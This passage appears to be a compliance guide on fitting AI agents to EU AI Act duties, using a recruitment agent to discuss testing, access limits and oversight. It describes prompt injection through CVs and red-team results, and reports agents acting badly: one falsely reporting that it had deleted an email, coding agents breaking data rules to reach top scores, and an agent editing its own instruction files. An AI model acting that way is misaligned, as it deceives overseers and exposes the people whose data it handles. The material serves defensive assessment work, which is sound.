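For each harm, the register should also list measures in the order that Article 9(5) sets: design first, then controls, then information and training for deployers. For rejection emails, letting the agent write drafts but not send them is a design measure, an hourly sending limit is a control, and a warning in the manual is information. A register that lists only the warning has a gap, even if the warning is accurate.

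The number of actions an agent takes also affects whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Even at a rate of one wrong rejection per 1,000 applications, an agent that handles 50,000 applications a year would wrongly reject 50 people.

#### Foreseeable misuse and other agents

Foreseeable misuse includes ordinary behaviour by busy people as well as hostile inputs, which raise separate security questions. A recruiter might tell the agent to reject everyone who scores below 70 to clear the inbox. A manager might use it to rank existing staff for redundancy, or a client might ask for someone "young and energetic". For each case, the register should state whether the agent would comply and which tools it would use.

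According to *Recital 65* of the Act, the instructions for use should include known or foreseeable circumstances of misuse that may create risks. The recital also states that providers should not have to train the system further to address misuse, but encourages them to consider it. A provider can often use a simpler measure, such as a setting that blocks bulk rejections.

Since foreseeable misuse also covers interaction with other AI systems, the register should include the agents that outsiders use. An applicant's agent and the company's could keep rescheduling the same interview even if each works properly alone. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research showing that adaptive pricing algorithms at German petrol stations colluded, which raised margins. The analyst should list every outside system that can exchange messages with the agent, and the provider should test the agent against a stand-in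 for each type.

Article 9(3) limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this leaves out unforeseen harms that emerge from real-world interaction. This objection weakens over time because Article 9(2)(c) requires the provider to evaluate risks that appear in post-market monitoring data. An unforeseen harm should therefore enter the risk register once it has happened, but this is too late to protect the first people affected.

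### Why one accuracy figure says little about a long task

Article 15(1) requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently throughout their life. The provider must also declare in the instructions the accuracy levels and the metrics used, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before launch.

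Vendors often offer a single figure as proof, such as "99% accuracy in matching CVs to job requirements". This figure may accurately measure one judgement, but a recruitment agent might take 20 steps to handle an application, including opening the file, finding the right vacancy, checking each requirement, updating the status and writing to the applicant.

Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time, the errors are independent, and neither the agent nor a person corrects them. The chance of getting two steps right is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. The chance of getting all 20 right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times:

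0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

If an agent completes each application in 20 steps and succeeds 99% of the time at each step, about 18 in every 100 applications would contain at least one error. At 95% per step, only about 36% would be error-free (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36), and almost two thirds would contain an error. To complete 95% of 20-step tasks without an error, the agent would need to succeed about 99.7% of the time at each step.

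An agent's errors at different steps are rarely independent. If an unusual CV format confuses the agent at every step, the errors fall on the same few applications. In a 20-step task with 99% accuracy per step, the share of error-free tasks can be as high as 99% if all the errors fall on the same applications, or as low as 80% if each error falls on a different one. At 95% accuracy per step, the share can be anywhere from 95% down to zero. Per-step accuracy alone is therefore not enough to work out the success rate for the whole task.

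The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects errors. An agent that finds a calendar full can try another week. If the agent or a person corrected half of all errors before they mattered, the success rate would rise from 99% to 99.5% per step, and from 82% to about 90% over 20 steps. Some errors can't be corrected, such as a rejection that has already been sent. An early mistake can also make later ones more likely. For example, an agent that opens the wrong vacancy will check every requirement against the wrong list.

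The calculation shows why a figure for a single step is weak evidence of how often the agent completes the whole task. To measure that, testers have to run the whole task repeatedly and count the completions.

### Do accuracy, consistency and robustness suit agents?

More fundamentally, Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the measures in Article 15 work for tasks with a clear right answer, such as image recognition, but are poorly suited to agents.

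Gardhouse and colleagues say that measuring accuracy requires a standard for correct outputs, which many agent tasks lack. Their example is an agent that allocates limited housing assistance while balancing efficiency, fairness and local priorities, where several allocations could be defensible. Consistency has the same weakness, because testers usually measure it as variation in accuracy or robustness over time. Robustness is the most relevant of the three, since it concerns stable behaviour under changing conditions, but Article 15(4) mostly treats it as resistance to technical faults, with backups and fail-safe plans as the main remedies. They conclude that this approach largely misses agents that pursue a goal in unintended ways or fail only after long interaction with people.

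The main illustration is Project Vend, in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude found suppliers and stocked drinks that employees wanted. But it sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and lost money over the month. At one point it proposed to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When told it was a computer program, it tried to contact the company's security team.

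Anthropic repeated the experiment months later with better models, better oversight tools and a second agent acting as chief executive. The system performed much better in Anthropic's own offices. But at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the agent handled some tasks well in both rounds and failed unpredictably at others.

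Project Vend is good evidence that success in one setting may not carry over to another, but it is weaker evidence that nobody can measure an agent's performance, because a shop has measurable results. Anthropic could have set a limit in advance, such as no selling below cost without approval, and counted how often Claude broke it. This test would not require a list of the tricks customers might use to get a discount.

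Article 9(8) allows for tests of this kind. It requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, but it doesn't require the metric to be the accuracy of a single output. The housing agent's provider can't prove that an allocation is the only correct one, but it can test whether the agent stays within budget, ignores characteristics it must not use, treats identical applications alike and refers disputed cases to a person. Gardhouse and colleagues call Article 9 a "partial corrective" to Article 15.

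This answers much of the criticism, but the provider chooses its own limits and may choose easy ones or leave out one that turns out to matter. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) asks the standards bodies to explain how accuracy, consistency and robustness apply to open-ended tasks. Until they do, the gap register should record why each limit is appropriate and whether the agent met it.

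### How reliably agents repeat a task

Tests published in 2026 suggest that a single successful run is weak evidence of reliability. Barres and colleagues gave eleven models 100 everyday office tasks and ran each task three times. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 68.2% of runs. It solved 84.0% of tasks at least once but only 50.0% all three times.

If all the tasks had been equally hard for the agent, a 68.2% success rate would have produced three successes in a row on about 32% of them. The actual figure was higher because the agent was dependable on some tasks and poor on others. A tester who runs each task only once can't tell which tasks the agent does dependably.

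Performance also varied by type of task. Across the models, agents passed 92.8% of technically difficult checks, but only 61.3% of organisational checks that called for discretion and fairness. Letting models reason for longer reduced failures to take required actions by 30%, but failures to avoid forbidden ones by only 10%. A vendor that proposes a higher reasoning setting as the remedy should therefore test separately whether the agent takes forbidden actions. The average agent outscored professionals who did the same workdays on everything except discretion, where it did no better.

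A steady overall score can hide unstable results on individual tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of a coding agent on a mid-range model, chosen because it was expected to vary. The overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but of 32 scenarios, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), overall scores varied by 0.6 to 3.9 points between rounds, while the same agent's results on the same task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five attempts, but passed only 12 of them every time.

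Agents can do much better when the task is clear. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 computer tasks that had written instructions and a defined way to check the result. The model averaged 90.8%, with a variation of 1.8 points between rounds, so it must have done most tasks well in most rounds. Booking an interview resembles these tasks, but deciding what to tell a client about a rejected applicant is closer to the tasks that Barres and colleagues set.

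*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each five times per task on two benchmarks. Accuracy rose much more than reliability across these releases. The paper scores consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and one that succeeds in four scores only 0.36. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, so a vendor that reports consistency must report success too.

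Rabanser and colleagues recommend that firms require minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent leaves the pilot stage, with stricter levels for agents that act without review. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare but severe failures.

A high score can be a sign that an agent broke the rules. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, with 52 runs for each of six combinations of agent and model. Agents broke the rules on using data in ten of the 312 runs, and those ten included the seven highest scores. A firm that picked the best result without checking how the agent got it would have picked one obtained by breaking the rules.

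### Tests that would close the gap

A provider can turn these findings into a test plan. The Act sets no numerical thresholds, so those below are examples for the recruitment agent.

| What to measure | Threshold set in advance | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the whole task | At least 95% of runs | 100 varied invented applications, five runs each, from arrival to final email |
| Repeating the result | Same shortlisting decision in all five runs for at least 95% of applications | The same runs |
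| Forbidden actions | None in 300 runs | 300 varied situations in which the agent might reject someone without approval or write to the wrong person |
| Reworded instructions | Success falls by no more than two percentage points | Five wordings of each vacancy with the same meaning |
| Faulty tools | No duplicate or missing emails | Calendar and email tools return errors in a fifth of calls |

The number of test runs determines how much can be concluded when an agent breaks no rules. An agent that breaks a rule 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent runs without breaking it (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so 300 clean runs are reasonable evidence that the true rate is below 1%. Five clean runs show very little, because an agent that fails 45% of the time has the same 5% chance of passing them all. The test situations must also resemble real use, because 300 copies of one easy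 case would only show that the agent can handle that case.

The test with faulty tools addresses Article 15(4), which requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors in itself and its surroundings. Firms often offer a backup plan as evidence. A backup can restore the applicant database, but it can't recall an email or stop an agent from resending one because the email tool reported an error after sending it. Most of the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested handled faulty tools well, but they differed widely in how well they handled rewordings of the same instruction. A vendor's report that covers only technical faults may therefore omit the more revealing test.

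Before grading these lines 3, an assessor should check that the thresholds are dated before the results. Besides the details that grade 3 always requires, the report should give the number of runs and every failure, including those on tasks the agent completed on another attempt. A deployer can't normally run the whole plan, but it can ask the vendor for this report and repeat a few cases with its own vacancies.

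### What Article 10 covers

Article 10 covers the data that developers use to fit a model's parameters (training data), tune the model (validation data) and check it independently before launch (testing data). *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, a presentation by the head of the standards group on data (Davenport, 2025), quotes the main requirement that these data sets be relevant and "sufficiently representative". They must also be as free of errors and as complete as possible for the intended purpose. The provider must document where the data came from, how it prepared them and, for personal data, why they were originally collected.

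A data policy and a bias report, the typical evidence, can support many of these lines if they concern the right data. A vendor that trained its ranking function on past applications should be able to show which occupations, countries and age groups the data include. A general policy on data quality would score only 1.

A vendor's obligations are less clear when another company trained the underlying model. Gardhouse and colleagues describe two readings of "training data". The narrow reading covers only the data that the vendor used to adapt the model. The broad reading also covers the data used to train the original model, which the vendor may never have seen. Under either reading, the vendor needs testing data suitable for recruitment.

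The 2026 amendment makes it easier for deployers to test for bias. These tests may require sensitive information, such as applicants' ethnic origin or health. The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such information for this purpose in exceptional cases. A new Article 4a extends that permission to deployers, under the same strict safeguards. The staffing company could therefore check its own agent for bias where strictly necessary, instead of relying entirely on the vendor's figures.

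### What an agent retrieves and remembers

Article 10 largely leaves out the information an agent gathers during use. A recruitment agent, for example, reads new CVs, retrieves job descriptions, searches the web and may keep notes from earlier vacancies. Even if the vendor's training data were faultless, the agent could still reject people because it retrieved an outdated job description.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 10 assumes a finite data set to which a provider can apply safeguards before launch. They cite Article 17(1)(f), which requires procedures for data operations carried out before, and for the purpose of, placing a system on the market. They conclude that the Act combines continuous risk management with data rules that mostly end at launch. Their reading of Article 10 is fair, but several other duties cover data used after launch.

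| Information | What can go wrong | Duties that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Job description from the company's files | An outdated requirement excludes qualified people | Article 26(4): the deployer must ensure that input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative |
| Online profile found by a web search | The profile belongs to someone with the same name | Article 9 risk management; Article 15(4) on errors in the system's surroundings; the GDPR's accuracy principle |
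| Notes on which applicants a manager liked | Past preferences influence later rankings | Article 9; possibly Article 15(4) on feedback loops; GDPR limits on purpose and storage |
| Details an applicant gave for another vacancy | The agent reveals them to a different client | Article 9; GDPR purpose limitation |

It is unsettled whether saving notes on managers' preferences counts as learning under Article 15(4). The provision requires providers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, but only for systems that "continue to learn" after launch. A vendor might say that an agent that saves notes isn't learning, because its underlying model doesn't change. The safer reading is that it is learning, because the notes can change later rankings in the way the provision aims to prevent.

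The deployer's data protection impact assessment can also cover information the agent retrieves and remembers. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that such assessments work best when the processing is stable enough to describe in advance. If the deployer writes only that the agent "processes application data", the assessment probably doesn't cover the agent's web searches or notes.

The firm can close the gap by adding two lists to the agent's inventory entry. The first covers every source the agent may consult and who is responsible for keeping each source current. The second covers what the agent may store, for how long and for which vacancies, and who can delete it. If the agent doesn't need to keep information about applicants between vacancies, switching off that memory is simpler than governing it.

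The vendor should then test the agent with its memory in place. One way is to run the same invented applications through a fresh copy and a copy with three months of notes, then compare the rankings. Someone has to be able to explain any difference, though it isn't necessarily a fault. The vendor should also delete an invented applicant's record and ask the agent about that person. If the agent can still give the applicant's salary expectations, its memory still holds data that was deleted from the database.

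## Gaps in access rights and security

Reliability tests show how an agent behaves when nobody is trying to interfere with it. Article 15 also requires a high-risk system to withstand attacks. The damage an attacker can do through an agent depends largely on which accounts the agent uses and what those accounts allow it to do.

### The duty in Article 15(5)

Article 15(5) contains the cybersecurity duty, as the European Commission's page shows. A high-risk system must withstand outsiders who try to use its weaknesses to change what it does, what it produces or how well it works. Nannini and colleagues cite paragraph 4 for this duty, but in the adopted text that paragraph covers errors, faults and feedback loops. An analyst who copies their reference could mistakenly file a backup plan as evidence of protection against attackers.

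The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. For weaknesses specific to AI, they must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. The paragraph lists tampering with training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause the model to make mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. It helps to put prevention, detection and response on separate lines in the register, because a vendor with a filter for suspicious CVs has some evidence of prevention but may have no way of noticing an attack that gets past the filter.

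Article 15(5) concerns attackers. If an agent deletes a mailbox by mistake, Articles 15(4) and 9 apply. Excessive access rights make both attacks and mistakes worse, so reducing those rights produces evidence for several lines of the gap analysis.

The duty falls on the provider, but the deployer's IT department often creates the accounts. The instructions for use should therefore list the rights the agent needs. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow those instructions, so granting more rights would breach it. If the instructions don't mention rights, the register should record a gap for the vendor to close.

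### Why ordinary access management misses agents

Firms usually manage access for employees and for fixed programs. An employee gets an account suited to the job, is responsible for how it is used, and loses it when they leave. A fixed program, such as a nightly backup, gets the rights it needs for the few operations in its code. An agent's code does not show which rights the agent will use, and the agent can use them hundreds of times before anyone checks.

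The quickest way to connect an agent is to give it an existing login, either an employee's or one that several programs share. The agent can then do everything that login permits. A recruiter may need to open salary files and delete duplicate records, but an agent that books interviews does not need to do either.

Sharing a person's login with an agent also makes the records unreliable. If the recruitment agent works through a recruiter's account, the log lists the recruiter as the sender of a rejection even when the agent sent it. The IT department also can't block the agent's access without blocking the recruiter's.

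Surveys from 2026 suggest that these arrangements are common. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports answers that 228 IT and security professionals gave the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, in January. Respondents could choose several answers about how their agents identify themselves:

- 52% used an identity belonging to an application or workload.
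- 43% used a shared or generic account.
- 36% gave the agent its own dedicated identity.
- 31% let agents work under a human user's identity.

Of the respondents, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. The report also says that 68% of organisations cannot clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. That overstates the result, because the figure includes everyone who did not answer "very clearly", and 69% agreed they could trace an agent's action to its context or to whoever started it.

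A larger survey by Postman, which makes tools for connecting software, had similar results. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that about four in ten of the survey's nearly 9,000 respondents had not worked out how agents should identify themselves. Fewer than a quarter of companies kept a list of their agents, and only 9% had a process for retiring agents, which can otherwise keep their access long after a project ends.

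Companies that sell products in this field paid for both surveys, and Aembit, which sponsored Baron's, helped write its questions, so the exact percentages deserve caution. Still, in another Cloud Security Alliance survey (2026), commissioned by the identity company Strata, 84% of organisations doubted they could pass an audit of agents' behaviour or access controls.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an agent mistakes text it is processing for an instruction. A language model receives the vendor's instructions, the recruiter's request and the applicant's CV as one stream of text. It cannot reliably tell, as a recruiter could, that the applicant has no authority to give it commands, so the agent may follow a command written in the CV. Such commands can also come from web pages, emails or calendar invitations.

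*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes vulnerability to prompt injection as a structural feature of agents built on language models rather than a fixable bug. But models differ widely in how well they resist it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The competition also tested whether an attack could stay hidden from a user who sees only the agent's final reply.

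A low success rate is less reassuring when attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 39% over 100 attempts (1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 0.39) and about 92% over 500. Real attempts are not independent, since an attack that fails once will often fail again. But a recruitment agent has to read applications from anyone, so the staffing company can't limit who tries.

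Newer models still have this problem. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for resisting direct attempts to override its instructions, but 97.13% when the attack came through other content. The lower figure matters more for an agent that reads outsiders' documents. *FrontierBreach*, an office-work benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, records successful attacks on leading models from every provider.

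### Harm through permitted rights

Conventional access control checks whether an account may perform an action, and an agent manipulated by prompt injection can pass that check. Suppose the recruitment agent may read applicants' files and send email. An outsider who has neither permission could submit an application containing text that causes the agent to email a file to the wrong address. The file and email systems would both allow this because the agent's account is authorised for each action.

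Security researchers call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone without authority gets an authorised program to act on their behalf. The survey of attacks and defences that Nannini and colleagues cite found that existing defences reduce individual failures but do not prevent harm within permitted access rights or stop a compromise in one tool from spreading to others.

Spain's data protection authority offers a quick way to spot the most exposed agents. Adam Leon Smith, one of Nannini's co-authors, describes the authority's "rule of 2" in a short summary of their paper. Under this rule, an agent should not do all of the following without human oversight:

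- process untrusted input
- access sensitive data
- take autonomous action that affects people

The staffing company's agent reads strangers' CVs, opens personal files and sends rejections, so it does all three. The company could remove the third by letting the agent draft rejections but not send them. The rule comes from data protection guidance and does not define compliance with Article 15(5). An agent that does only two can still cause harm, for instance by rejecting every applicant without opening a confidential file.

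### What happened when researchers attacked working agents

Shapira and colleagues ran a red-team study, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. They gave six agents email accounts, chat access, persistent memory and the ability to run commands on isolated machines. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers.

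The researchers identified at least ten significant security breaches. Agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, and one handed over a list of 124 emails. Another refused to reveal a social security number when asked for it directly, but disclosed it when the same person asked for the whole email. In a third case, an agent disabled its owner's email setup to protect an outsider's secret and reported that it had deleted the message containing the secret, which was still in the mailbox.

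Other attacks failed. One agent rejected more than 14 variations of a request that relied on fake signs of authority. Another refused to alter email records, although it shared storage with the mail server and may have had the technical means to change them. That refusal was the right outcome, but an analyst should still record a gap because it depended on the model's behaviour on that occasion, with no separate control to prevent the change.

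The study shows what can go wrong, but Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often it does. They tested early software with no restrictions on its tools, so a firm that limits its agents properly should expect fewer breaches. The study also gives a reason to distrust short tests, since several researchers failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded.

### Limits that the model cannot override

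Many vendors restrict an agent by writing rules into its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each request. Nannini and colleagues argue that a rule such as "do not delete files" is not a security control, because the model may not follow it. Injected text can contradict the rule, and the model may break it even without an attack. The limit needs to be in the connected software, where it applies regardless of what the model outputs.

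An agent that summarizes a user's emails has to read the inbox but never has to send or delete anything. A firm can therefore give the agent's account read-only access and connect it through an interface with no send or delete function. If a malicious email contains an instruction to empty the inbox, the agent cannot do so, whatever the model outputs.

This is the principle of least privilege: each account gets only the rights its task requires. The table applies it to the recruitment agent.

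| Aim | Written rule | Enforced limit |
|---|---|---|
| No rejection without approval | "Ask before you reject anyone" | The agent's account can save drafts but not send them |
| No deleted applications | "Never delete records" | The database gives the account no right to delete |
| No mixing of clients' data | "Use only this client's applicants" | The database returns only applicants for the current vacancy |
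| No mass mailing | "Do not send bulk emails" | The mail server blocks the account after 20 messages an hour |
| No unapproved programs | "Do not run code" | The agent has no tool that runs code |

An agent should also have no wider access rights than the person it is working for. Otherwise, a junior recruiter who cannot open salary files could ask the agent what they contain. The agent also must not be able to change these limits. In the red-team study, agents could edit the files containing their own operating instructions, so a rule in those files could disappear.

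Even with a well-enforced limit, the email agent can write a misleading summary. If it also has a web tool, it may be able to pass on what it has read, so the tool combinations in the risk register need checking here too.

The Act does not explicitly require limits of this kind. Nannini and colleagues infer the requirement from what Article 15 has to achieve, and a provider could argue that another measure suits its risks. For a harmless action, a filter and a clear instruction may be enough. Relying on an instruction alone would be much harder to defend when the agent can reject applicants or reveal their files. The draft cybersecurity standard may eventually settle how far this duty goes.

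### What tighter access costs

Least privilege works best with a separate identity for each agent, short-lived credentials and a rule for each type of action. All three make an agent less convenient to run, which helps explain why firms skip them.

An agent with a separate identity has its own account, a named owner and its own log entries, and the firm can suspend it without affecting anyone else. Setting this up takes work, and the agent will stop whenever it needs a file that only the recruiter's account can open. In Baron's survey, 43% of respondents estimated that building and maintaining a typical agent's login takes between one and ten days of work, while 32% did not know.

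Even well-organised companies may let agents share credentials. Pogorelec reports that companies which design their software connections first were more likely to give every agent its own identity, but 43.2% of them let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of other companies. The companies that design connections first run more agents, which may explain the difference. A policy requiring separate identities therefore earns only grade 1 until someone has checked the accounts.

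A credential is the password, key or digital token that an agent presents to other software. A short-lived credential expires after a few minutes or a single task, so a thief has little time to use it and a forgotten agent loses access automatically. Many firms use long-lived credentials instead. In the survey Strata commissioned, 44% of respondents used or planned to use fixed keys for their agents, and 43% usernames and passwords, according to Business Wire.

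Short-lived credentials complicate long tasks, because an agent that waits two days for a manager's reply needs a new credential before it can continue. If the service that issues credentials fails, every agent stops. Short lifetimes also don't prevent an agent compromised by prompt injection from acting while its credential is valid.

Authorisation by action type addresses that problem more directly. The staffing company could let the agent read applications at any time, book interviews only for shortlisted people, and reject applicants only with a recruiter's approval. The agent then loses some freedom to solve unusual problems. For example, if an applicant can't attend an interview and suggests a colleague instead, the agent has to hand the case to a person.

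Nannini and colleagues also propose reducing an agent's rights according to how much the company trusts the input. For example, an agent that has just read an outsider's document might lose its right to send email. Applied strictly, this rule would stop a recruitment agent from doing its job, because every application comes from an outsider. The company could instead use one component to read CVs and another to write to applicants, and pass only fixed fields between them, such as a name and a date. An attacker might still influence an applicant's score, but could no longer control what an email says.

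Researchers have begun to measure how much security safeguards reduce task completion. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* describes a safeguard for groups of agents that stopped every attack in one benchmark. In another benchmark, agents using it completed on average 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than with safeguards on each agent separately. That drop could take an agent's completion rate from 97% to below a 95% threshold, so the provider should repeat its reliability tests after tightening security.

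### Using the OWASP list to find missing lines

OWASP, a non-profit organisation best known for its lists of software security risks, published a similar list for AI agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes the list as a response to real incidents, drawn up with hundreds of experts. The table adds an example for the recruitment agent and the part of the Act that a gap would mainly fall under.

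| OWASP risk | Example | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | Text in a CV redirects the agent | 15(5) |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses its email rights to send out files | 15(5), or 9 if there is no attacker |
| Identity and privilege abuse | A leaked login opens every client's records | 15(5) |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Someone has tampered with a calendar connector | 15(5) |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent runs a program that nobody approved | 15(5) |
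| Memory and context poisoning | A false note changes next month's rankings | 15(5) |
| Insecure communication between agents | A forged message appears to come from a client's agent | 15(5) |
| Cascading failures | One wrong status causes errors in three other systems | 15(4) |
| Exploitation of human trust | A polished explanation persuades a recruiter to approve a bad rejection | 14 |
| Rogue agents | The agent conceals what it did, without any attacker | 9 and 14 |

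An analyst can check which register line covers each of the ten rows. The evidence behind the rows is uneven, since the launch post names an incident for only six. One of those incidents is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed an attacker to extract data without the user doing anything. The list does not measure how often each problem occurs, and following it does not create a presumption of conformity with the Act.

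OWASP's principle of "least agency" goes beyond access rights. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains it as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for a safe, bounded task. Under this principle, the staffing company would first ask whether an agent should write to rejected applicants at all, and then decide which email rights it should have.

### Telling a real limit from a written one

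The assessor needs to know what happens when the model does not follow its instructions. The tests below check this in a copy of the system with invented applicants. The IT department and the vendor should agree to the tests beforehand.

| Test | If the limit is real | If it exists only in writing |
|---|---|---|
| A technician uses the agent's credentials to try a forbidden action directly | The connected software rejects it | The action succeeds |
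| The vendor removes the written rule, and a tester asks the agent for the action | The agent cannot complete it | The agent completes it |
| A junior user asks for a file that only managers may open | The agent cannot retrieve it | The agent shows the file |
| The agent and a recruiter each change one application, and a colleague reads the log | The colleague can tell who made which change | Both changes carry the recruiter's name |
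| A technician tries an expired credential and a retired agent's login | Both fail | At least one works |
| The IT department withdraws the agent's access during a task | The agent's next action fails, and the recruiter can keep working | The agent continues, or the recruiter loses access too |

The direct attempt in the first row is the most informative test because it bypasses the model. If the database rejects a deletion attempted with the agent's credentials, no wording of a request can get past that restriction, whereas a refusal by the agent shows only how the model answered one request. The tester should try every forbidden action, since an account that can't delete records may still be able to overwrite them.

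Specialists can also test for prompt injection by placing harmless instructions in invented documents and recording both what the agent attempted and what the connected software allowed. If a report lists thousands of blocked attacks, the assessor should ask how many different kinds the testers tried. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large count may hide repetitions of one attack.

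On the evidence scale, a rule in the system prompt is grade 1, a permission setting that the assessor has seen in the live system is grade 2, and a dated record of the software rejecting the forbidden action is grade 3. The deployer can run most of these tests itself if it controls the accounts, but will usually need the vendor to remove the rule from the system prompt.

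## Gaps in human oversight and record-keeping

Access limits stop an agent from doing things it should never do, but they can't show whether a particular rejection it is authorized to send is a mistake. To identify such mistakes, the Act relies on human oversight (Article 14) and logs (Article 12). Most firms can produce an oversight policy and an application log, but these usually leave gaps when the system is an agent.

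### What the overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording of the provider's duty to design for oversight. Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table pairs each item on that list with a test that the staffing company and its vendor could run on a copy of the system, using invented applicants.

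| Point | The overseer must be able to | Test |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong | The vendor makes the agent read the wrong vacancy, and the recruiter notices from the normal screen |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | The firm puts invented bad rejections in the queue and counts how many the recruiter approves |
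| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter explains what a score of 72 means and what it leaves out |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter fills one vacancy without the agent, ignores a recommendation, changes a ranking and reopens a closed application |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | The recruiter presses stop halfway through a batch, no more emails leave, and a list shows which tasks are unfinished |

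Point (d) needs several tests because disregarding, overriding and reversing an output are different abilities. Driouich and colleagues record a gap unless an overseer can do all three, each within the time the operation allows. For example, a recruiter may be able to change a ranking but not reopen an application that the agent closed an hour ago.

Point (e), which requires that the system can be stopped in a safe state, is harder to meet for an agent than for a chatbot, which does nothing more once it stops generating text. When someone stops the recruitment agent, it may have booked an interview but not yet invited the applicant, and ten rejections may be waiting in the mail server. If the stop button halts the model but those emails still go out, the system has not stopped in a safe state.

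Article 14(3) of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Rejecting an applicant needs closer oversight than changing a calendar entry, and an agent that works overnight needs different arrangements from one that asks before each step. A firm that applies one oversight procedure to all its agents therefore has a gap for at least some of them.

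Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without people. Paragraph 3 calls for more oversight of more autonomous systems, yet firms buy these systems to spend less time supervising them. The paragraph doesn't require a person to watch every step, however, so a provider can concentrate people's attention on a few actions if it can justify the choice from its risk assessment.

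The provider builds oversight measures into the system or specifies them for the deployer to carry out. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must follow the instructions for use (paragraph 1) and give its overseers training, authority and support (paragraph 2). If monitoring gives the deployer reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must tell the provider and the authority without undue delay and suspend use (paragraph 5). Deployers often miss these duties. The IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, written before the postponement, lists "That is the vendor's job" among the misconceptions its author meets in practice.

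### Why a written policy earns grade 1

Suppose the staffing company promises "a human in the loop for all significant decisions" in its AI policy. The policy rates grade 1 at most on the evidence scale because it is only a document and its wording is vague.

Melanie Fink, a professor of European law who wrote a 2026 commentary on Article 14, points out that "human in the loop" has no single meaning. She says in Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) that it can describe an engineer at the training stage, an official who reviews individual outputs, or someone who can stop the system. The company's policy would fit any of them because it doesn't specify who the person is, which actions they see, or whether they see them before or after the agent acts.

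Fink organises the requirements around the overseer's authority, their comprehension of the system and the environment they work in. An assessor can ask the recruiter whether they can overrule the agent without asking their manager, whether they can explain why it ranked a particular person last, and how many approvals they handled yesterday alongside what other work. Files usually contain something on authority and comprehension, such as a job description and a training certificate, but rarely anything on workload.

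For grade 2, the assessor should see the live approval setting, a rota with names and recent decisions. Even these may show little about whether oversight works. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a community post on a European Commission website, distinguishes between documenting that oversight occurred and showing what it involved for a specific decision. Grade 3 therefore requires testing the person and the agent together. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) cites effective oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance testing can't easily address.

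### Approval, live monitoring and later review

A person can approve an action before the agent takes it, watch the agent while it works, or review its actions afterwards.

| Form | Suits | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
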